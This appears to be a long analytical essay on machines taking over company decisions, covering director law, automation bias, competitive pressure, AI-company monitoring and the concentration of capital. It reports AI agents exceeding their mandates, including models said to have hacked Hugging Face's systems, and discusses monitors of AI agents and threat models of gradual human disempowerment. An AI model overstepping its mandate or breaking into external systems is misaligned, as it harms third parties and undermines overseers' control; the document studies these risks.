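Even a strict rule that directors must be human lets them rely on machines for almost everything they know. A Delaware director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an expert chosen with reasonable care. Software probably doesn't count as an expert, because the Delaware Code refers to a "person". But an officer can put the software's analysis into a report, and the director can rely on that report.

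The same statute is stricter about decisions made in advance. Directors who act by written consent can have it take effect later, for instance when a certain event happens, but only within 60 days, and they can withdraw it before it takes effect. So a director can't consent once to everything a program will ever decide, but could consent again every 60 days without reading anything.

British directors must exercise independent judgment, which ought to rule this out, but the duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe it to the company, so the company usually has to bring the claim, and it is unlikely to do so while the decisions are making money. Directors must consider employees' interests, but employees have no general right to sue over a breach. Shareholders have more power, since a majority can normally remove a director in both Britain and Delaware.

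Indian law might also make someone behind the board liable. Jain notes that liability can extend to anyone on whose advice or instructions the directors are accustomed to act, and thinks this could cover whoever set up the AI system or habitually deferred to it. This is useful when a controlling shareholder has built a program to get his own way, but it fits less well when a company rents the same general-purpose model as thousands of others, because the supplier may not know that the company exists.

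Since November 2025 British directors have also had to verify their identity before they act. If a machine's plan ruins a company, its creditors can therefore look up a real person, and a court can question, fine or ban that person and perhaps order compensation. Requiring a natural person as director ensures that there is someone to blame, but that person may have had little to do with the plan.

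## When a person holds the post but a machine decides

A human director can satisfy company law and still approve whatever the software proposes. The director might do this out of laziness or good sense. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, even a careful owner who wants only the best for her company can find it worthwhile to stop making decisions herself.

### Why a sensible owner stops looking

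The model has a boss with formal authority and a subordinate, for example the owner of a company and her manager. They need to choose a project, such as a site for a new factory. The projects look alike at first and at least one would be a disaster, so anyone who has learned nothing about them does better to choose none than to guess.

The owner studies the projects, and with probability *E* she learns what each would bring. If she does, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If not, she depends on the manager, who learns the same things with probability *e* and, if he does, recommends the project that suits him best. She approves it because his favourite is, on average, better for her than no project. If neither of them learns anything, no project goes ahead and she gains nothing.

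In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and one of them is worth *B* to the owner and the other nothing. Let *a* be the probability that the manager's favourite is also hers. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own effort, is

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*a*·*B*

The first term covers the cases in which she decides, and the second covers those in which the manager does.

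As a hypothetical example, if *B* is 100, *a* is 0.8, and the owner learns enough to choose half the time and the manager 60% of the time, the owner's expected gain is 50 + 24 = 74. She makes 50% of the decisions, the manager makes 30%, and in the other 20% of cases nothing happens.

Now she replaces the manager with an AI system that learns enough 98% of the time, while she learns enough only 5% of the time. Her gain rises to about 79.5. She makes 5% of the decisions and the machine makes 93%, although her formal authority is unchanged.

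She would gain even more, 89.2, if she had the machine and kept studying the projects as closely as before. But the extra study raises her gain by only 9.7 points with the machine, compared with 23.4 with the human manager. If the time it takes is worth 15 points to her, she should do the extra study when she employs the manager and stop when she gets the machine.

| Arrangement (illustrative numbers, before the cost of the owner's effort) | Owner's gain if *a* = 0.8 | Owner's gain if *a* = 0.5 |
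|---|---|---|
| Human manager; owner informed half the time | 74 | 65 |
| AI system; owner informed 5% of the time | 79.5 | 51.6 |
| AI system; owner informed half the time | 89.2 | 74.5 |

The last column shows the danger if *a* falls to 0.5, perhaps because the developer has updated the system or the owner's own aims have changed. She would lose 9 points with the human manager, but she loses about 28 with the machine. If she knew about the fall, she would go back to studying the projects, because that would again be worth about 23 points. Aghion and Tirole assume she does know, but a real owner would find out mainly by looking closely at the projects, which she has stopped doing.

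A machine might serve her better than the manager did. The manager in the model may prefer a project because it brings him perks or makes him look able, and software has neither motive. But the higher *a* is, the less reason she has to check, so a trustworthy machine would end up making even more of the decisions.

Machines remove one reason for leaving a subordinate alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager whose boss often overrules him searches less for good projects, so a boss may do well to look less closely. Software presumably searches just as hard however often its user says no, so the main reason not to check it is the time checking takes. But AI agents can also leave a supervisor less time for each check. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss with more subordinates learns less about what each is proposing, and is more likely to approve a proposal unexamined when the decision is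 urgent. Someone who supervises 50 agents, each of which can produce a new plan every few minutes, has both problems.

### How well people check a machine's advice

The owner in the model works out how much checking is worth her while. Real people may check less than that, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

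People in recent experiments did not simply believe machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Amazon's warehouse managers also kept overriding their staffing software.

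That experiment could detect only errors of commission, because the participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw the advice. Errors of omission may matter more at the top of a company. A plan to close a plant could have every figure right and still leave out a cheaper option that nobody in the boardroom has thought of.

People also check less when checking is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

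*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

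This should reassure people whose company has an attentive chief executive with her own money at risk, but it is less reassuring when a manager has to review 200 recommendations in a morning. Although he is an expert, he works under the same conditions as an online worker and has a strong incentive to finish quickly.

More accurate systems may be harder to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments on ways to help people judge an AI system's output, and concludes that it is difficult to help people who know the system is usually, but not always, right. A director who has found nothing wrong with 99 proposals will probably read the hundredth less carefully than the first.

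Governments have long relied on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Green later studied official policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that the policies can make a faulty system look safe enough to use. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it was suitable and that the planned oversight worked.

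Some people take decisions back from machines. A 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites, found that they at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. But judges know their own cases, and these judges had no competitors.

One remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer, which reduces their reliance on it, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Recording their first decisions also makes it possible to measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes doing this by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong one from the system. A board could do the same by having its directors write down their own choice first. But this takes up time the machine was supposed to save, and it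 works only while the directors can form a judgement without help.

Asking the machine for an explanation is less reliable. Explanations can make people rely on the machine more, and they help mainly when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A director can check in a minute that a supplier's price is the lowest of five. A forecast of demand for cars in 2035 might take months to check, however clear the explanation.

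### Competition and the cost of checking

Companies that keep checking a machine's decisions may lose out to competitors that don't. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), through a story in which rival firms sell software that reads a company's messages and accounts and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Companies that automate fewer decisions fall behind, so others copy the leaders, and some even replace their chief executives with software.

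The most automated companies then start trading with each other in fields such as construction and utilities. They negotiate so quickly that companies outside the group can't keep up. Critch calls this network the "production web". Its companies sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they harm consumers. The companies still have human directors, but the directors are overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

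Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business until they relax them. All three versions end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same in each. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, and that people would also need to reduce the pressure.

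The ending of this scenario needs much stronger assumptions than its beginning. Software that did what a company's shareholders wanted would not destroy the water supply, since shareholders need water too. Critch therefore has to assume that the software's real objectives are opaque, left over from its early training, and different from what anyone intended. The beginning requires only that some companies earn more when they take people out of decisions. A few ambitious owners would be enough to start the process, because an owner who doesn't insist on understanding every business she owns could start thousands instead of running a handful.

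Whether a company earns more without people depends on what their checking is worth. It pays a company to have a person review a decision if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the review catches an error, *L* is the loss the company avoids by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time. Aghion and Tirole derive a similar rule for a boss who is deciding how long to investigate a proposal. She should stop when the cost of waiting a little longer equals the chance of finding something in that time multiplied by the value of overruling the proposal.

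Suppose a reviewer finds a mistake in one of every 200 purchase orders, and each mistake would have cost £2,000. Reviewing an order is then worth £10, so if the review costs £15, the company should let the software buy on its own. But if a board has a 2% chance of catching a £100 million mistake over a factory, its review is worth £2 million, far more than a board meeting costs. Under the rule, people would therefore keep making the rare, expensive decisions, while software would take over the small, frequent ones.

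Better software shifts this boundary. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, *p* falls to a tenth of its old value, and further if reviewers stop paying attention because they rarely find anything. *c* rises if rivals can close a deal in minutes. Small decisions can also add up to a large one. A company might come to depend on a single supplier without its board ever voting for that, because the software placed 10,000 orders there that were each sensible on their own.

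The most serious gap in this sum is that *L* includes only the company's own losses. For example, software might schedule the maintenance at a chemical plant. A proper review costs £50,000 and has a 1% chance of catching an error that would cost the company £1 million and its neighbours £20 million. The review is worth £10,000 to the company and £210,000 to the company and its neighbours together. A company that cares only about profit will skip it, even if the owner is competent and the software works as she intended.

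Legal liability can make the company bear some of its neighbours' losses, provided that they can prove what happened and the company can pay. Other losses aren't covered. If a town depends on one employer and no longer has anyone there to argue with, its people have lost something, but no court will make the company compensate them for it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some of the same premises but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they agree that requiring a person to approve everything an AI system does usually fails, because the person ends up approving decisions without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins. But they consider this an extreme form of control and describe many others.

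People can decide what a system may do without reviewing each of its decisions. A company can audit the system before using it and at intervals afterwards, monitor it, and call in a person when something unusual happens. It can also give the system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically under set conditions. For example, a purchasing system might be allowed to spend up to £5,000 a day with approved suppliers, and stop if a price jumps by more than 10%.

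Owners have good reason to demand limits like these, since a runaway agent would be spending their money. Critch's argument is also much weaker against these limits, because they reduce the loss from an error without delaying every decision. They need not slow a company down much.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. They compare this with factories, where people once did most of the work by hand and now largely monitor machines and deal with breakdowns. They think market forces will drive most of the change because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

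Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these results. They probably did, but car crashes happen in public, and a regulator can take away the company's licence. A company whose software quietly treats suppliers or job applicants badly may never face similar exposure or penalties.

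They are well aware of this problem, and point out that meatpackers and steamboat companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. So the two sides disagree less about outsiders than their conclusions suggest. Critch also wants to change what competition rewards, but he is far less confident that familiar kinds of regulation can do it in time.

They disagree more deeply about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The contest in which AI models beat experienced people at predicting which new ventures would succeed tested a different kind of forecast, but the result is a reason to doubt their prediction. If they are wrong, other work could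 become like chess, where they concede that a person who teams up with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves.

One failed forecast would not refute them, because the core of their thesis, according to their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is a view of how technology and society affect each other. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, objects that AI could affect society gradually and still be more than just another tool. This seems right about control, since a company that handed its decisions to AI over 20 uneventful years would still have given them up.

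A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. It says that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they would do once machines had taken over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people would set the goals and supervise the work. That is a substantial job if the goals rule out most of what the software might otherwise do, but telling it to maximise profit within the law rules out rather little.

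Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using AI to oversee AI, with simpler and more dependable systems watching the more capable ones. This could make review quicker and better at catching errors. But the two systems may share a weakness, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did when both gave too much away. An AI reviewer can also rely too heavily on the assurances of other programs. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this in language models that look for security flaws in software.

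### Who decides at the AI companies

The companies that build these systems are a good case for comparing the two views, because they have the most capable AI, compete hard, and know the risks better than most.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that at this level Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) defines full autonomy as finding a problem, working out what to do, and building, testing and introducing the solution with no human involvement. The 26% figure is Anthropic's own assessment, using a measure it devised and based on Slack messages and other internal records.

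OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration*, saying that people still set its research priorities. So at both companies people choose the direction and supervise the work, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Choosing the direction can be a powerful form of control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a project in which Claude-powered agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The task had a measurable gap between the worst and best possible results. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, and the agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules that gave the 97% figure its meaning.

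Work at lower levels has changed in a way Critch would recognise. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review then became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

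Good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is evidence that AI can help people oversee AI. It is also an example of competitive pressure, because when people could not check the code fast enough, the company gave part of the checking to the system that had written most of it.

Anthropic's monitoring goes further in the same direction. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system flagged some 100,000 records a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them, or one for every four or five million decisions.

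Fifty cases might be enough if the monitoring software picks the right ones. No team of people could read a billion decisions, and reading the 50 worst is far better than approving thousands at random. But reviewers can't tell from those 50 what the software failed to flag, so they would also need to read a sample of the rest, chosen without the software.

People may also be losing some of their advantage in choosing what to do next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude judged the answers. In November 2025 Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 its successor did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the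 time.

Researchers therefore still have something to add, but a head of research who chooses from Claude's list of experiments is already in a similar position to the owner with the AI system. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Setting priorities also helps only if the agents keep to them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that agents exceeded their mandates in several cases that year. In one case, OpenAI models hacked the external systems of the start-up Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. The pause shows that OpenAI's managers could still stop the work, though only after the agents had broken in.

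### How to tell who has real authority

To find out who really decides in an organisation, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, while allowing for proposals the subordinate never makes because the boss would reject them. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to please. If suppliers have begun to tailor their bids to the purchasing software instead of the purchasing director, the software is probably choosing the supplier.

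*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for real human control. The system must respond to people's reasons, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could have changed it. A manager who is responsible on paper but neither understands the system nor can change it fails the second condition. In practice, the person in charge must be able to understand, refuse, reverse and replace what the machine does.

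**Understand.** She should be able to explain, without asking the software, why it chose this plan over the next best one and what would make the plan fail. She doesn't need to know how the software works, just as she doesn't need to know how her finance director's brain works. Evidence she can verify helps a lot. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who has learned nothing herself can sometimes still demand proof that a proposal isn't disastrous before she approves it, but only if the subordinate's information is of a kind she can check.

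**Refuse.** A right to refuse means little if superiors discourage its use, as they did at Amazon's BFI4 warehouse. So it helps to ask when someone last refused a proposal and what happened next. A long run of approvals could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading its proposals. A company can find out which by deliberately inserting a few bad ones, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-ray screens their security staff watch.

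Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the boss reverses the decision later, but only if the damage exceeds the cost of undoing it. Many companies will want to use AI agents this way. The arrangement works well for a bad order of napkins, which the company can send back, but badly for a factory closure, because by then the workers will have found other jobs and the machines will have been scrapped. People should therefore review decisions in advance when they are hard to undo, even if the amounts are fairly small. For example, a dismissal costs a company little, but the worker may not get the job back.

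An owner may have the right to cancel her contract with an AI supplier but be unable to run the company without its system, because the employees who knew how to do the work have left. The simplest test is to switch the system off for a week and see whether the company can carry on. Moving to another supplier may not help much if its model produces the same advice.

An owner who can do all four has real authority over her machines, but her workers and neighbours may have none, because she can do all this without consulting them.

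## Who controls the wealth when companies run themselves

Many people who expect machines to run companies also expect the companies' human owners to keep control. An owner can let software run a factory and still sell or close the factory, or replace the software. Whether this keeps the wider public in charge depends on how much control owners have in practice and on who the owners are.

### What shareholders can decide

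Economists call the owner's power "residual control rights", meaning the right to decide everything about an asset that contracts and the law leave open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea in 1986. These rights matter because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. Suppose a baker rents an oven under a contract that fixes the rent and the hours of use but doesn't mention pottery. If the baker wants to fire pots in it, the owner decides whether he may.

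In a large company, no single person has all these rights. The company owns the oven, the board decides what to do with it, and the shareholders own only shares. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means examined America's 200 largest companies outside banking. They concluded that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. Ownership had become separate from control in these companies. Shareholders still received dividends but had little to do with how the companies earned them.

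If software replaced those managers, shareholders would keep their legal powers but might achieve less with them. They could vote out the directors, but the new directors might rent the same software. Selling their shares would leave the software running the company for someone else. In Delaware the board decides whether to pay a dividend, so software that drafted the board's budgets would influence how much money reached the owners.

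Shareholders could also dissolve the company, which ought to stop the software. In Delaware this normally takes a proposal from the board and the votes of a majority of the shares, and in Britain it takes 75% of the votes cast. But the owners would be closing a profitable business to regain control of its buildings and bank accounts, and the more money the software was making, the more they would lose.

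An instruction to maximise profit within the law rules out so little that software would make many of the choices that residual control rights are supposed to reserve for owners. A sole owner can at least change the instruction at any time, but someone who owns a thousandth of one per cent of the company through a pension fund can't, and may not know that she owns it.

### Why existing owners might gain power

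*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that money will buy more power once AI can replace human labour. Today investors can easily buy machines but have trouble hiring talented people, who are rare, hard for anyone without the same skills to recognise, and often committed to their own projects. Investors therefore have to bet on founders, some of whom become rich. An AI system with the same talent could work for anyone who paid for the computers, so a poor person with a good idea would have much less to offer.

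Laine worried that society would have less reason to care about people at all, while those who already had power became more effective and harder to remove. He was less concerned about inequality between people.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, every fortune grows at the same rate and nobody can work their way up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a similar, simple model in which whoever controls this year's resources also controls the resources they produce next year. He considered the model untenable as a description of the facts, but thought that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrived might last for a very long time.

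In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expect wealth to become more unequal. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when production needed both capital and labour. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries.

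If robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Adding machines remains useful no matter how few people there are, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100%. People could still have jobs, perhaps even well-paid ones, but wages would be a tiny part of all income.

Ownership of the machines would then matter a great deal. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Many Americans have most of their wealth in a house, which produces nothing that an automated economy needs. Private companies, whose shares small investors can seldom buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

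The wealth gap widens without limit only if some people persistently save more or earn higher returns, and no war, tax or spendthrift heir breaks up their fortunes. Under those assumptions, the most patient of those who started richest, or their heirs, eventually own nearly everything.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global, highly progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit that it would slow growth by discouraging saving. The tax would have to be global because robot factories could go almost anywhere, and high returns would let investors shift their capital between countries quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other, she would have twice as much there after about a decade at a 5% annual return, or after a year at 100%.

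### How far the capital share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he describes two ways it could. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. Or people could keep earning wages while capital grew without limit, until wages were a negligible share of income.

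For capital to grow without limit, one more machine must always earn enough to make someone build it. If *A* is the yearly return on an extra machine when machines are already abundant, δ the share of its value it loses each year, and ρ the return savers demand for waiting, then growth continues only while

*A* > δ + ρ

Fast progress makes it harder to keep accumulating capital because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

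Obsolescence is probably a weaker brake than this suggests. An old chip loses value largely because new ones do more for the same money, so next year's investment also buys more computing. The 30% rate is also for the newest AI hardware, not for buildings or power lines.

A capital share of 70% would also be enough to cause much of what Trammell and Patel fear. If people owned all capital as unequally as American households own shares, the richest 1% would receive about 38% of national income from their capital. Capital as a whole is less concentrated than shares, so the true figure would be lower, but the country would still be very unequal.

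Albrecht's objection to the tax is more damaging. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4% after tax, and the government takes half of what capital earns. Investors will then build fewer machines, until those that remain earn 8% before tax. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. In the simplest model of this kind, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. A global tax would stop investors from moving their capital to another country, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

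This is a good reason not to impose such a tax while most people still live on wages. The objection is weaker once few people do, because someone with no wages or shares is better off with a payment than without one, even if the economy grows more slowly.

Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat tax on spending, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving. But it would not change who owns the machines, so it would protect people's incomes better than their influence.

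### Why ownership might not be enough

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that human owners will keep either their share of the wealth or their control. His main example is Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocrats had become minor or irrelevant, often without a revolution.

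The new fortunes came from factories, canals and railways rather than from the landowners' farmland. Many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they had little need for a landowner's money. A landlord could set the rent for a wheat field because he knew what it would yield, but he didn't know what a cotton mill would earn on the same field, so much of the gain went to the mill's owner.

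Millidge argues that index funds won't protect investors, because they hold today's large companies and most of the growth from AI may come from new ones. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about private companies, but they expect the rich to invest in them early, while Millidge expects much of the gain to go to AI systems.

Even small losses to newcomers would add up. If existing owners keep 99% of the wealth in each round of growth and newcomers take 1%, the owners' share falls by half after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value. If they captured half, their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds. Both calculations treat all the wealth in each round as new, so owners who also keep what they had before would lose ground more slowly.

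The comparison with aristocrats is weaker on the most important point, which is who keeps the money. Mill owners were people and could keep what they earned, but under present law an AI agent's earnings go to its owner. Millidge's leak therefore makes people poorer as a group only if AI systems come to hold wealth for themselves. He admits that companies have little economic reason to build such independent systems, but thinks they could arise through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy.

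Some readers also questioned the comparison when Millidge reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that most of the nobility is gone. The surviving heirs may well live comfortably, but they no longer run Europe. Another reader argued that people would keep most of the capital if their AI systems were fully loyal and as good as any rival's. It would be as if the aristocrats of 1800 had employed industrialists who wanted only to make them richer. This argument is right, but it assumes that someone has found a way to make AI loyal without making it perform worse.

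Millidge's last reason is that investors have less information than managers and less time for each company, so they mostly just prevent the worst abuses. He expects both gaps to grow when the managers are AI systems that work faster than people and in industries that people barely understand. People could then lose control while they still owned everything. This is the same problem Berle and Means found, but with managers that are much harder to follow.

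### Growing richer while losing influence

People influence an economy through their work and spending as well as through what they own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and that pay for labour has long been around 60% of it. Companies therefore have to make things people want and treat workers well enough to keep them. Workers can strike or refuse to join a harmful business, and customers can boycott it. If machines do the work and companies buy mostly from each other, workers and customers lose much of this power.

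Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth could hide the change, since people would mainly notice that they could afford more each year.

A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose two groups each own £100 of capital, which earns 10% a year. One group, the savers, reinvests everything. The other group, the spenders, lives on part of its income, so its capital grows at 6%. After *t* years the spenders' share of the total is

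1 / (1 + (1.10/1.06)^*t*)

| Years | Savers' capital | Spenders' capital | Spenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 | 50% |
| 10 | £259 | £179 | 41% |
| 30 | £1,745 | £574 | 25% |
| 50 | £11,739 | £1,842 | 14% |
| 100 | £1,378,061 | £33,930 | 2.4% |

After 50 years the spenders are about 18 times as rich as they were and can spend about 18 times as much each year. But if both groups hold shares in the same companies, the spenders have lost power over those companies, even though nobody has cheated them. After 30 years they own just under a quarter of the shares and can no longer block a vote that needs 75%, such as one to dissolve a British company.

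The spenders may also be poorer in some ways. After 50 years, the total wealth of the two groups has grown 68-fold, but the amount of land is the same. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, the spenders can afford only about 27% of the land they could have bought at the start. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people in this way for land, energy and raw materials until some people could no longer afford necessities. They call this absolute disempowerment. It need not happen if people can do without the scarce things or already own enough of them.

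The savers could be a few patient families, as Trammell and Patel expect. But families have to spend some of their income on living expenses. A company whose software never pays a dividend could come much closer to saving everything it earns, because it has no one to support.

### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an extreme case, a battery company that replaces its inventor with a program that designs better batteries, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Each decision makes sense as a way to make a profit, but together they leave the company with hardly any connection to what people want.

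If software also makes the investments, the result is what Alexander called "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". A mining company might make robots out of steel and sell them to a steel company, which would use them to mine and make more steel. The two companies could keep growing without selling anything to people.

This could happen only if the two companies could get ore and land, and a human owner could refuse to sell. But the owner might be another company whose software sells to the highest bidder, which would be the steel company. The loop would then grow with the formal consent of owners who weren't paying attention.

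Automated companies that trade with each other could still have human shareholders, who could demand dividends and spend them. Companies already trade with each other, as when a steelworks sells to a carmaker, so such trade alone isn't a warning sign. A better one would be profits that companies reinvested year after year while no owner could withdraw them. At the extreme, the companies would have no human owners. Software can't own shares, but two companies might own each other, as in Shawn Bayern's scheme for LLCs. If courts allowed that, no person would head the companies or make their decisions, and the people affected would have no one to hold accountable.

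### Who would decide under each remedy

Governments could spread ownership of companies more widely, own companies themselves, tax the use of AI or limit what automated companies may own. These measures would change who receives the money more than who makes the decisions.

| Remedy | Who would receive the money | Who would decide what companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad share ownership | Everyone who holds shares | Boards, and the funds that vote for small investors |
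| A public wealth fund | The state, or citizens if the fund pays them a dividend | Boards, with the fund's managers voting for the state |
| A tax on AI use | The government of the country where people use the AI | The same owners and managers as before |
| Limits on what automated firms may own | The companies' human owners | Those owners, within limits that legislators set |

Trammell and Patel suggest several ways to broaden ownership. Governments could help small investors pool their savings to earn the same returns as large investors, make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, and give money to people who inherit little. They could also require everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth. In the example with two groups, requiring the savers to spend 4% of their capital each year would keep both groups at 50%.

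Giving every citizen a few shares in every company would recreate the conditions Berle and Means described. Everyone would get dividends, but nobody would own enough to challenge the managers. To challenge them, small shareholders would need to vote together, for example through funds whose members choose how the fund votes and can dismiss the people running it.

A public wealth fund concentrates shareholder votes in one public owner. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. With a large enough stake, a fund could replace a company's board, and voters could replace the government that oversees the fund. Such a stake would also give ministers enormous power over companies. Kazakhstan's fund has announced an AI director for its own board, so public ownership does not guarantee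 that a person makes the decisions.

In a footnote, Trammell and Patel consider a state that owns all capital. AI entrepreneurs could still compete with each other, so the state would not have to plan production. People would choose what to consume and vote on who received the income, but they would leave all decisions about production to the machines.

Taxes on AI use would start from a government's need for revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

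(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when the government taxes it. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when the capital share is 40%, and under 10% when the capital share is 90%.

Irwin and colleagues propose research into a token tax, a surcharge (10%, for example) on the price people pay AI companies for tokens. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so poorer countries without data centres would also get some. The companies that supply the computing power would check the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues judge the risk to innovation to be low, but they also call for economic models to test the tax's effects.

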